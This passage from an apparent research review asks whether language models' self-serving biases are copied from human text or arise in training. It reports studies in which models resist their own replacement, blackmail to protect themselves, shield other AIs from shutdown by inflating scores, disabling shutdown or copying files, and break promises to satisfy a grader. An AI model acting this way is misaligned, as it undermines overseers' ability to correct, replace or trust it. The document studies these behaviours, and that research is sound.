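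The models also differed from people in how closely the amount they gave Person X followed their judgment of him or her. In one version, participants could give Person X up to 30 cents, although the models' money was imaginary. People gave an average of 3.9 cents to a Person X who favoured the man and 9.8 cents to one who said that the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. Claude gave nothing to the first and 15 cents to the second in every session. GPT-4o gave almost the same amount to both, 14.0 and 14.9 cents, despite its poor judgment of Person X. Claude therefore exaggerated the human pattern, while GPT-4o barely showed it. Differences in later training explain this more easily than a habit that both models copied from similar text.

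### Praising Putin by choice

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. They often relieve it by changing the belief. Someone who opposes a policy but agrees to write an essay in favour of it may come to like the policy more. Changing a belief in this way is closer to making excuses than Bayesian hypocrisy is, because the person ends up with a view that justifies what they did.

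In people, the effect depends heavily on choice. Someone who freely agreed to write the essay is more likely to change their mind than someone who can blame a boss for ordering it. A model that had copied the human pattern should therefore change its view more when it seems to have had a choice.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for an essay praising Vladimir Putin, an essay criticising him or, as a control, an essay on an unrelated subject. In some conversations they told GPT-4o which kind of Putin essay to write. In others they said it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because they already had more of the other.

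They then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o to rate Putin from its broad knowledge, disregarding the essay. The questions covered his leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision. There were 900 trials, 150 for each combination of essay and instruction. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favourable to Putin:

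| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Criticising Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

GPT-4o's attitude to Putin differed by 1.76 standard deviations between the positive and negative essays when it had no choice of which to write, and by 2.32 when it appeared to have one, an increase of about a third. Choice also made GPT-4o slightly more positive about Putin after the control essay. Relative to the control, choice strengthened the effects of praise and criticism about equally, by 0.29 and 0.27 standard deviations.

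The gap was d = 3.23 without a choice and d = 4.18 with one. These effects are far larger than those in human studies, and the headline of the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) raises the possibility that AI is even more irrational than people. But the small variation between runs inflates d here, as in the word-pairing task.

GPT-4o might also have written better essays when it had a choice, and then found them more persuasive. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice.

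GPT-4o did show the human pattern, but about three quarters of the gap was there even without a choice, when people typically change their views little or not at all. The researchers accept that this part may have an explanation other than copied human psychology. A page of praise could make a text predictor's next remarks more favourable, regardless of why the page was written.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

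Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, think this simpler explanation is enough. They repeated the first of the two Putin studies three times, once through the chat website, once through the programming interface, and once as a single block of text with labels showing who had written what. Each time, they varied whether the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it.

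GPT-4o's ratings of the politician moved towards the essay's view in every version, even when the user had supplied the essay. Someone who has only read another person's essay has done nothing that needs justifying, so dissonance can't explain this result. Khullar's team found that models are more lenient towards an action when it appears in their own turn of the conversation. That seems to conflict with this result, but those models were judging the action itself, while GPT-4o was judging a politician.

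The objection doesn't explain the effect of choice. Cummins and colleagues repeated a study in which GPT-4o always had an apparent choice, so they never compared a choice with an order. They point out that arbitrary changes in a prompt can strongly affect a model's answers, and that nobody had shown that the effect of choice was any different. This concern is reasonable, since offering a choice requires different wording from giving an order. But an accident of wording would more likely shift all the ratings in the same direction, whereas the offer of a choice made GPT-4o more positive after praise and more negative after criticism.

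In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) said they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and had never said it was sentient. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence behind the objection.

Another possible explanation is that the model infers what sort of person is speaking, which requires neither discomfort nor an accident of wording. People who volunteer to write an essay praising Putin are more likely to admire him than people who are told to write one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of people admire him, and that 80% of admirers but only 20% of everyone else would agree to write the essay. Among the volunteers, the share of admirers is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. If everyone has to write the essay, it stays at 10%. A model that makes this inference should therefore predict that a volunteer will rate Putin more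 highly.

This is the same kind of inference as in the persona model, where the prompt changes the share of each character. It also resembles self-perception theory, which holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. If GPT-4o produced the effect this way, the effect does come from human text, but the model learned how opinions go with actions and would not need to have copied a wish to justify itself. One could check this by asking the model how a stranger who had volunteered to write the essay would rate Putin. If choice mattered as much for the stranger, the effect could be explained without anything special about the model's own case.

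Lehr and colleagues argue that the effect must come at least partly from human language, since that makes up most of GPT-4o's training data. This is plausible, and would be an interesting discovery because nobody previously knew that language carried the effect. But GPT-4o also went through post-training, which rewards an assistant for staying consistent and cooperative over a conversation, and the experiment didn't separate the influence of post-training from that of human language.

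### Defending a party that the model doesn't have

The conditions for motivated reasoning are well studied in politics. In a 2014 experiment on an American energy law, people moved towards their party's position if they expected to have to justify their party affiliation, but not if they expected to have to justify their opinion of the law. In a 2013 experiment, people followed their party on oil drilling and immigration only when they read that the two parties were sharply divided.

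Pate and colleagues gave these two experiments and two others to ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and several versions of Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Qwen. All ten are chat models, although the paper calls them "base LLMs", so the experiments did not test the effect of pretraining alone.

They compared models with people using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when unrelated and −1 when opposite. The highest value was 0.529, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. If there are no ties, the model and the human participants ordered about 76% of pairs of conditions the same way.

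Most of the other results were much weaker. Ten models and four experiments should give 40 correlations, but 18 are missing because the models too often failed to answer. Only three of the remaining 22 are positive and statistically significant. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered too rarely to be included in any of the experiments.

The missing answers may also have removed some of the most relevant cases. In the energy experiment, how often three models failed to answer depended on which motive the prompt was meant to create. A person who doesn't want to reach an unwelcome conclusion will usually still fill in the questionnaire, so the human data contain no equivalent pattern.

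The models did not respond to the conditions that bias people, but this is only limited evidence against copying, because the people in these experiments already had a party and cared about it. A model without a persona has no party to defend when it is told that it will have to justify its affiliation. The experiments show that the same instructions don't create human-like motives in a model, but they don't show how a model would reason if it had a side.

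The researchers partly addressed this by giving some models the demographic characteristics of the original participants, and still found no human-like pattern. But they did this only for the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, which used politicised claims about science and did not ask anyone to defend a party.

Models and people also differed in how closely they connected arguments with conclusions. In the two experiments that measured both, people's average support for a policy closely followed how strong they found the arguments for it compared with those against it, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. The models' correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. Motivated reasoning could contribute to the close link in people, because someone who has already chosen a conclusion tends to find the arguments for it stronger. But careful reasoning would also produce a close link, so the models'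 weaker link may only mean that they were less consistent. All ten models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

### Taking a side on request

Models do show something like motivated reasoning when a prompt gives them a side to take. Pate and colleagues contrast their results with two studies from 2025 that found this effect. Dash and colleagues assigned models personas with traits such as a political affiliation or gender, and Cho and colleagues assigned an occupation and a goal to models summarising legal material.

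The imitation account needs models to have this ability, because a model can't copy how interested people reason without having learned it. But using the ability for an assigned role is different from using it for oneself. If a lawyer asks a model for a summary that will help a client, any slant serves the client and comes from the instructions. The pleader described earlier, who grants exceptions to everyone, would write the same summary.

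In the same way, "You are the agent under review" may assign the model a side, as "you are the defendant's lawyer" does. That would explain why models could be partisan in Dash's and Cho's experiments but showed little human-like bias in the experiments by Pate's team, which gave them no side.

Researchers could test self-favouring more directly by checking whether models share two human habits: explaining success and failure in self-serving ways, and being too optimistic about outcomes one wants (wishful thinking). None of the experiments above asked a model to explain its own success or failure, or to predict an outcome it had some reason to want. GPT-4o had nothing to gain from a higher opinion of Putin, nor did Claude from a lower opinion of Person X.

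If models copied self-serving explanations from people, they should give them in the same roles that people do. A model speaking as a football coach should blame a defeat on injuries more often than one speaking as a reporter, as in the newspaper articles that Lau and Russell studied. The Assistant's position has no exact human equivalent, so its behaviour is harder to predict. When it fails at a task, it might blame an unclear request, as a defensive employee would, or apologise at once, as a shop assistant would.

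A model's explanations for its mistakes would also be hard to score, because a model that blames an unclear request may be right, and one that takes all the blame may only be polite. A tester would need failures with known causes, some the model's fault and some not, and would also need to ask the model about identical failures by another system. Otherwise, a model that accurately described its circumstances could look as self-serving as one making excuses.

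## Does the bias come from pretraining or from later training?

Most of the human writing a language model learns from is in its pretraining data. If models copied self-serving bias from that writing, base models should already have it in some form, and later training should mainly bring it out or suppress it. Experiments on other human-like biases somewhat support this. But the one experiment that could have traced self-serving bias to a stage of training found no clear source. Some later training also makes models bend rules for reasons other than copied human bias.

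### Biases that seemed to arrive with instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, usually the first step of post-training, trains a model on example requests paired with good answers. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on biases from classic psychology experiments.

One bias they tested was the certainty effect. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, people tend to switch to the $4,000. The researchers scored a model by how much more often it chose the $3,000 when that sum was certain than when it was not. They also tested belief bias, a content effect, by comparing syllogisms about familiar things with syllogisms about invented ones. A score of 1 is the strongest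 possible human-like bias, 0 is no bias, and −1 is the strongest possible bias in the opposite direction.

| Bias | GPT-3 → text-davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

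Every score in the table rose with tuning, although results for a third bias were mixed. This suggested that later training makes models more biased.

However, a model that doesn't understand the question and guesses will also score about zero. In early trials, the base models kept writing further questions instead of answering, so the researchers read their choices from the probabilities those models gave to the permitted answers. The tuned models wrote their answers out, so the two columns of scores come from different methods.

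*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives another reason for caution. The base version of T5 scored 23.0% on a standard four-option multiple-choice exam, where guessing would get 25%. A model that can't yet answer test questions may have biases that such a test can't detect. Lampinen's team had also found content effects in larger base models, so this kind of bias can exist before instruction tuning.

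### Swapping the training data

The 2025 study tested whether instruction tuning creates biases or brings out ones the base model already has. It used two base models that already had instruction-tuned versions. OLMo-7B had been tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5-11B had been tuned on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

The researchers then tuned each base model on both datasets, a method they call cross-tuning. If instruction data creates the biases, an OLMo tuned on Tulu should resemble a T5 tuned on Tulu. If the biases come from the base model, the OLMo tuned on Tulu should instead resemble an OLMo tuned on Flan.

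Chance also affects training, for example through the order of the examples. The researchers therefore trained each combination three times with different random seeds and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases. Some biases were near zero with one seed and large with another. Even the averages over three seeds matched the original tuned models only moderately, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

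Each model now had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers measured how far apart these lists were. For any one model, let *a* be its average distance from the other models in its group, and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. The silhouette score is the average over all models of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

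| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models with the same base were 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data. When the researchers used scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, grouping by instruction data also beat chance, but grouping by base model still worked better (0.066 versus 0.034).

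The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data in this experiment. But a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The base models also differed in more than the text they learned from. T5 is larger than OLMo and, unlike OLMo, has separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer. Either difference could affect the biases.

To check the result, the researchers analysed six models that other groups had tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more alike. Grouping the models by base model again worked better, at 0.096 against 0.014. Still, there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect split would occur by chance one time in ten.

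The training was also lighter than that of commercial assistants. For the 12 main models, the researchers trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole network, using example answers but no human preferences or rewards. Heavier training might preserve less of the base model's pattern.

### A pretraining bias that people don't have

A bias can come from the base model without being a copy of a human one. People accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. Flan-T5 did too, accepting valid arguments with believable conclusions 50 percentage points more often than valid arguments about invented things (a score of 0.50). The original tuned version of OLMo accepted those with believable conclusions 32 points less often (−0.32).

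This difference remained after the swap. OLMo averaged −0.20 with Tulu and −0.23 with Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 with Tulu and 0.10 with Flan. It is one of the study's clearest cases of a bias that depends on the base model, yet OLMo's bias is the opposite of the human one. OLMo also learned from human writing, so something other than straightforward copying must have produced this tendency. Showing that a bias comes from pretraining is therefore not enough to support the imitation account.

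A bias that becomes visible only after tuning could still have been copied from humans. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a latent bias, which the model has acquired but may not show, from the bias that testers observe. Under the persona selection model, for example, a base model could have learned an excuse-making character that rarely appears until post-training makes it more likely. Comparing a model before and after tuning can show when a bias becomes visible, but not always whether the model learned it in pretraining or later.

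### Changing what a model reads about "us" and "them"

Researchers can test the effect of training text more directly by changing it. Hu and colleagues, who had found that web text leans towards "we" and against "they", fine-tuned three families of models on tweets by American Democrats and Republicans, then had the models complete the openings "We are" and "They are" again.

Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 82% higher after "They are". After it, these figures rose to 361% and 550%.

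The researchers also trained seven copies of a small version of GPT-2. One copy learned from all the tweets, and the others from tweets without half or all of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences, or both. When the researchers removed all the sentences of both kinds, the biases fell to about the level of the original GPT-2 or lower, and the preference for "we" almost vanished.

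This is good evidence that a model trained to predict group-favouring text will write group-favouring text, which must be true if the imitation account is right. But the tweets were concentrated partisan writing used after pretraining, and the test had the model write more sentences of the same kind. It did not measure whether a model trained on Republican tweets would excuse a Republican for something it condemned in a Democrat.

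Hu and colleagues also compared base models with instruction-tuned models of the same size. The tuned models were less hostile towards "they", although the difference missed the researchers' strict threshold. The tuned models were not detectably less favourable towards "we". Developers have obvious reasons to train insults out of an assistant but fewer reasons to notice mild self-praise, so a preference for "we" or "I" might survive post-training more easily than hostility.

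### Pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers rarely repeat it with different text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model received an ordinary mixture of text. Another received text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. The other two received the ordinary mixture plus about 1% of machine-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

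The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. The misaligned action, meaning the one its developers would not want, was one that would help an AI with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in a held-out set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

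| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% is not a strong preference for it. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that training on text about well-behaved AI leads a model to make good choices than that ordinary text causes bad ones.

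The filtered model is more informative about what models copy. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on held-out questions by 18 points, even though nearly all the writing about people remained. If those choices came only from human selfishness, the removal should have made little difference. The result supports the idea that models learn self-protection partly from fiction and speculation about machines. The experiment doesn't show where the remaining 22% came from, and human text is one possible source.

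All four models then went through the same post-training, on example conversations and on preferences between answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on the ordinary mixture. Changing about 1% of the pretraining text therefore still made a large difference after post-training. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining worked almost as well.

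Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on the ordinary mixture. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If the same is true of excuses, a base model trained on many of them won't necessarily become an assistant that often makes them.

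The researchers had the resources for only one training run per mixture, and their post-training did not include the reward-based methods that leading developers now use. More importantly for the imitation account, they varied text about AI, not text in which people excuse themselves. Their results make it plausible that pretraining on human excuses could affect how an assistant judges its own case, but they don't show that it does.

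### Moral biases that the base model lacked

Some biases seem to start in later training. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to people and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People often prefer inaction too (omission bias), but the participants did not share the models' preference for "no".

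*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat version showed both biases strongly, and the other two showed neither.

Omission bias is therefore a counterexample to the argument that if people share a model's bias, the model must have copied it from them. The base model was trained on plenty of human writing but didn't show the bias. Neither did Centaur, which was trained on people's actual choices as well as their writing. The bias could still be latent, but it would have to stay hidden even in a model trained to behave like participants in experiments. Maier attributes both biases to training the model towards what its developer and users considered good chatbot behaviour.

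An omission bias would make a model more lenient in the Harbor example, because letting an agent stay online until Monday means doing nothing. But unless the bias were stronger in the model's own case, the model would be equally lenient with Harbor and with itself, and the exception gap would be zero.

Later training may work against self-favouring in some situations. In problems where self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, the models were more willing than people to donate money or help a competitor. The researchers suspect that training for helpfulness contributed to this. Such training might do less to stop a model from making excuses for a narrowly failed security check, because that doesn't look like a choice between selfishness and generosity.

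Results from other studies are also mixed. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that a bias towards options with higher relative rewards can appear without fine-tuning or human feedback. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which assistant training made models less accurate at simulating people. Post-training can strengthen one human-like bias while making a model less human-like overall, so neither effect alone predicts what post-training does to self-serving bias.

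### Learning what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning could create self-serving behaviour that was absent from the training examples. Instruction tuning teaches the model to reproduce answers that someone has already written, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers. Training then strengthens whatever earns a high score from a grader, often an automatic program, so the model may learn to make excuses if they raise its score.

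*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models come to pursue the grader's approval instead of what their developers want. The two usually require the same behaviour, so the researchers had to make them conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse.

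Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

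The documents probably made promises more prominent in general, so the differences are more informative than the separate rates. Both versions came from the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain why the late version was so much more sensitive to the grader. In 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as the run went on, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. When researchers trained another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

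The models sometimes stated this explicitly in their written reasoning. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, so the model decided to satisfy the grader.

Breaking a promise because doing so is rewarded is self-serving in the everyday sense. However, Højmark and colleagues did not test whether o3 would excuse another agent for breaking the same promise. A model that applied the rule "do what your grader rewards" to every agent would have no exception gap. The early and late versions also came from a special training run, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

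The results still support part of the later-training account because they show that reinforcement learning can give a model a growing incentive to bend a rule. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* similarly finds that such training can increase motivated reasoning.

### Taking credit for success

The cross-tuning experiment did measure self-serving bias as psychologists usually define it. It took 30 of its 32 tests from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, and one of them concerns explanations of success and failure. The test tells a model that it has either completed a task successfully or failed at it, then asks how far internal factors explain the result, on a seven-point scale. The score is

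(rating after success − rating after failure) / the larger of the two ratings

A model that answers 6 after a success and 3 after a failure scores 0.5. GPT-4o averaged 0.59, which was probably well above the typical score. Malberg and colleagues appear to list the biases from highest to lowest average score across 20 models, and self-serving bias comes below one that averaged 0.24.

The test closely follows human studies, but a high score isn't necessarily favouritism. Success is some evidence of ability, so a fair judge could also give more credit for a success than blame for a failure. The test can't rule this out because it doesn't include matched results by someone else. The benchmark's scenarios put the model in the role of a manager at a company, so a high score might only mean that the model can imitate how managers talk about their results.

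Three other tests in the benchmark do compare the model with someone else. In one, the model explains a controversial action either as the person who did it or as an observer. It gets a high score if it attributes its own action to circumstances but the other person's to character, which is close to an exception gap. The second measures whether the model sticks to a questionable decision more firmly when the decision was its own. The third measures whether it predicts better luck for itself than for others.

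These are GPT-4o's scores and the averages for the cross-tuned models:

| Test | GPT-4o | OLMo with Tulu | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking credit for success | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Excusing its own action | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Sticking to its own decision | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Expecting better luck | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

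Itzhak and colleagues treat any score between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, none of the cross-tuned averages shows a bias on the three tests that compare the model with someone else, so these tests show no bias to attribute to either pretraining or later training.

The test about success showed slightly more bias, but the amount barely differed between base models, with averages of 0.10 for the six OLMo models and 0.11 for the six T5 models. Instruction data made a slightly larger difference, with averages of 0.13 for the Flan models and 0.08 for the Tulu models. T5 trained on Flan scored 0.03, 0.14 and 0.30 with its three seeds, so even this difference is small compared with the effect of chance. The averages also differed from the scores of the original tuned models, which were 0.21 for OLMo and 0.02 for T5. The conclusion that biases come mainly from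 pretraining describes the overall pattern across 32 biases, which self-serving bias does not visibly follow.

The 43-point difference between the two Qwen3-30B models in the Migliarini team's replacement scenarios remains better evidence on self-favouring, because the models differed only in their post-training. But we can't tell from it where the bias started, since post-training might have created most of the bias in one model or removed much of it from the other.

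Pretraining may therefore well be the main source of a model's general pattern of biases, at least in small models with light tuning. Nobody has shown the same for self-serving bias, and post-training currently better explains why some assistants favour themselves so much more than others.

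## What tests could separate a copied bias from an interest of the model's own?

A single exception gap fits all four accounts, so measuring it more precisely won't reveal where it came from. Researchers could learn more by changing something that should affect the gap on one account but not on another. They could have the model write as a person, raise what it stands to lose, give it a different identity, alter its pretraining text, or test it before post-training. Similar experiments exist for most of these changes, though few measured an exception gap. Their results count against the idea that models protect one fixed system, but they are much less useful for telling whether the bias was copied or came from later training.

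### What each account predicts

Suppose the company in the Harbor example also employs records clerks, and any clerk who fails a monthly audit must stop work until a review. The model writes the ruling of a clerk who has herself failed by one point, then the same clerk's ruling on a colleague with the same result. This gives an exception gap for a human in the model's position. In their simplest forms, the accounts predict the following:

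| Change | Imitation | Interest | Later training | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The model writes as a human clerk | Clerk's gap is about as large as the model's | Clerk's gap is near zero | Clerk's gap is smaller, if training shaped only the Assistant | Clerk's gap is as large, if the wording matches |
| (b) The model has more to lose, the clerk does not | Model's gap grows only as a person's would | Model's gap grows | Model's gap grows if training rewarded avoiding that loss | No change |
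| (c) The model gets another identity | Gap follows the new identity | Gap stays with the real system | Gap shrinks, if training tied it to one name | Gap depends on how familiar the name is |
| (d) Pretraining contains fewer or more self-serving passages | Gap shrinks or grows | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| (e) The base model gets the same cases | Gap is present for some characters | No gap | No gap | Gap is present, if wording causes it |

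Row (b) needs an extra comparison because people probably make more excuses when they have more to lose, and a model that copied them well would too. If the model's gap is wider when it is threatened with deletion instead of a pause, the tester should also threaten the clerk with dismissal instead of a pause. Equal growth in both gaps would fit copying, while growth in the model's gap alone would better fit an interest of the model's own.

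Row (d) needs a control as well. Deleting passages in which people excuse themselves also deletes a lot of ordinary first-person writing, so a second model should be trained with the same amount of harmless first-person text removed instead.

### Gaps of 30 and 28, or 30 and 5

Suppose the model's own gap is 30 points, as before, and a tester runs 100 pairs for the clerk. In one hypothetical result, the model waives the rule for the clerk in 42% of pairs and for her colleague in 14%, a gap of 28 points. In another, the rates are 20% and 15%, a gap of 5 points.

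Chance could produce part of either difference. In the original example, the model reversed itself in its own favour in 32 of 100 pairs and against itself in 2, so the standard error of its gap is

√[(0.32 + 0.02 − 0.30²) / 100] = 0.05, or 5 points

If the clerk's gap has a similar error, the 95% interval for the difference between the gaps is about 14 points either way. The interval for the 25-point difference in the second result would then run from 11 to 39 points, which excludes zero. For the 2-point difference in the first, it would run from −12 to 16, so that result doesn't show that the gaps are equal. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take nearly 800 pairs.

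With enough pairs, a result of 30 and 28 would be evidence against an interest in the model's own operation, because the model has no stake in the clerk's job. The result would fit copying, but it would also fit a wording effect if both prompts say "you" in one case and use a name in the other. The model might also be taking the side of whoever it is writing for, which the tester could check by having it write for an auditor who has no stake in either case.

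A result of 30 and 5 would be consistent with the model having an interest of its own, or with post-training that affected only the Assistant. But a model would also behave this way if it had copied self-protection from stories about machines, or if it had learned that clerks are sticklers. To check for that last possibility, the test needs several human characters, including some known for making excuses.

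One experiment illustrates this last problem. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 human roles in scenarios where an AI can protect itself by blackmailing someone. In one scenario, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 11% when it was given the role of a school principal. The drop is consistent with the second pattern, but it may also reflect moral standards that came with the role, since people expect a principal to set an example. A role without that expectation, such as a salesman with a quota, would be a fairer test.

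Wording can matter too. *ABHBench* (2026) puts a model in the position of an android that must decide whether to shoot. Some models' shooting rates changed significantly when the researchers rewrote the prompts in the third person but kept the scenarios the same.

### Protecting a colleague

In the closest test of (a) so far, the threat is to a third party rather than to the model being tested. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes protect another AI from shutdown by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its files elsewhere. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the rate of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between the AI and human versions.

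A model's wish to keep itself running doesn't easily explain why it would break rules for a human colleague. In most scenarios, the models also did more for colleagues they had worked well with, as people would. This resembles ordinary workplace loyalty, which a model could have learned from human text, although post-training in kindness could have a similar effect. The experiment never involved exceptions for the model itself, so it doesn't directly test whether models make excuses for themselves.

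### One model as incumbent and successor

The replacement experiment by Migliarini and colleagues is the largest test that puts one model in both roles, as the incumbent and as the proposed replacement. In one scenario, the new system scores higher on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 4 points. When the model is the incumbent, it acknowledges this in its reasoning, then turns to considerations the prompt had not mentioned: "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention."

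The researchers also added sentences to the prompts of two versions of Qwen3-30B. The table shows how often each version favoured itself in both roles:

| Added information or instruction | Instruct version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's utility above your personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
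| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The instruct version is the better guide because the thinking version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs even without an added sentence. The instruct version's resistance fell by 9 points when the successor was a descendant of the old model. An interest in keeping this exact system running doesn't predict that drop, since the old system still goes offline. An interest in the model's lineage or goals does predict it, but so does a copied human habit, because people often mind less when their own trainee takes over.

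The researchers take the remaining 32.1% as a sign of a robust objective that competes with instructions. That conclusion seems too strong. The milder request to put the company first had already removed 28 points, which is easier to explain if the model had assumed its role was to plead for itself. Some of what remained could be a failure to follow instructions.

Tests with real names showed a similar preference for models from the same family. As the incumbent, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. The researchers say they can't tell whether the preference comes from the models' knowledge of product families or from deliberate tuning.

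The role swap is good at detecting a double standard, but both roles are AI systems, so it doesn't test row (a). In a human version, which would be easy to write, a payroll manager would compare her own exam results with an applicant's, and then the applicant would compare the same results. If the model were equally biased in the human and AI versions, an interest in its own operation would be a poor explanation.

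### When the model has more to lose

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, varied stakes and beneficiaries separately. Nine models chose between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The tokens went to the model, another AI or a human. In some versions, they also determined how many extra processor cores the AI would receive. The researchers found the fixed amount at which each model switched between the gamble and the sure option. A lower amount meant more caution.

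If a model wanted computing power for itself, the offer of cores should change its choices more when the cores were for itself than when they were for another AI. Kimi K3 fitted this prediction, becoming more cautious only when the cores were for itself. Claude Opus 5 reacted in both cases and ended up equally cautious in each, GLM-5.2 reacted only when the cores were for another AI, and GPT-5.6 didn't react at all. These results give little support to the idea that the bias reflects an interest of the model's own. However, the test measured caution about gambles rather than excuse-making, and the researchers did not try to convince the models that the cores were real.

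The study also shows why varying the stakes alone isn't enough to separate a copied bias from an interest of the model's own. With ordinary money, four leading models became more cautious as the average payout rose from $10 to $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have reproduced a human pattern from their training data, or that post-training may have taught them to be more cautious when the consequences are larger.

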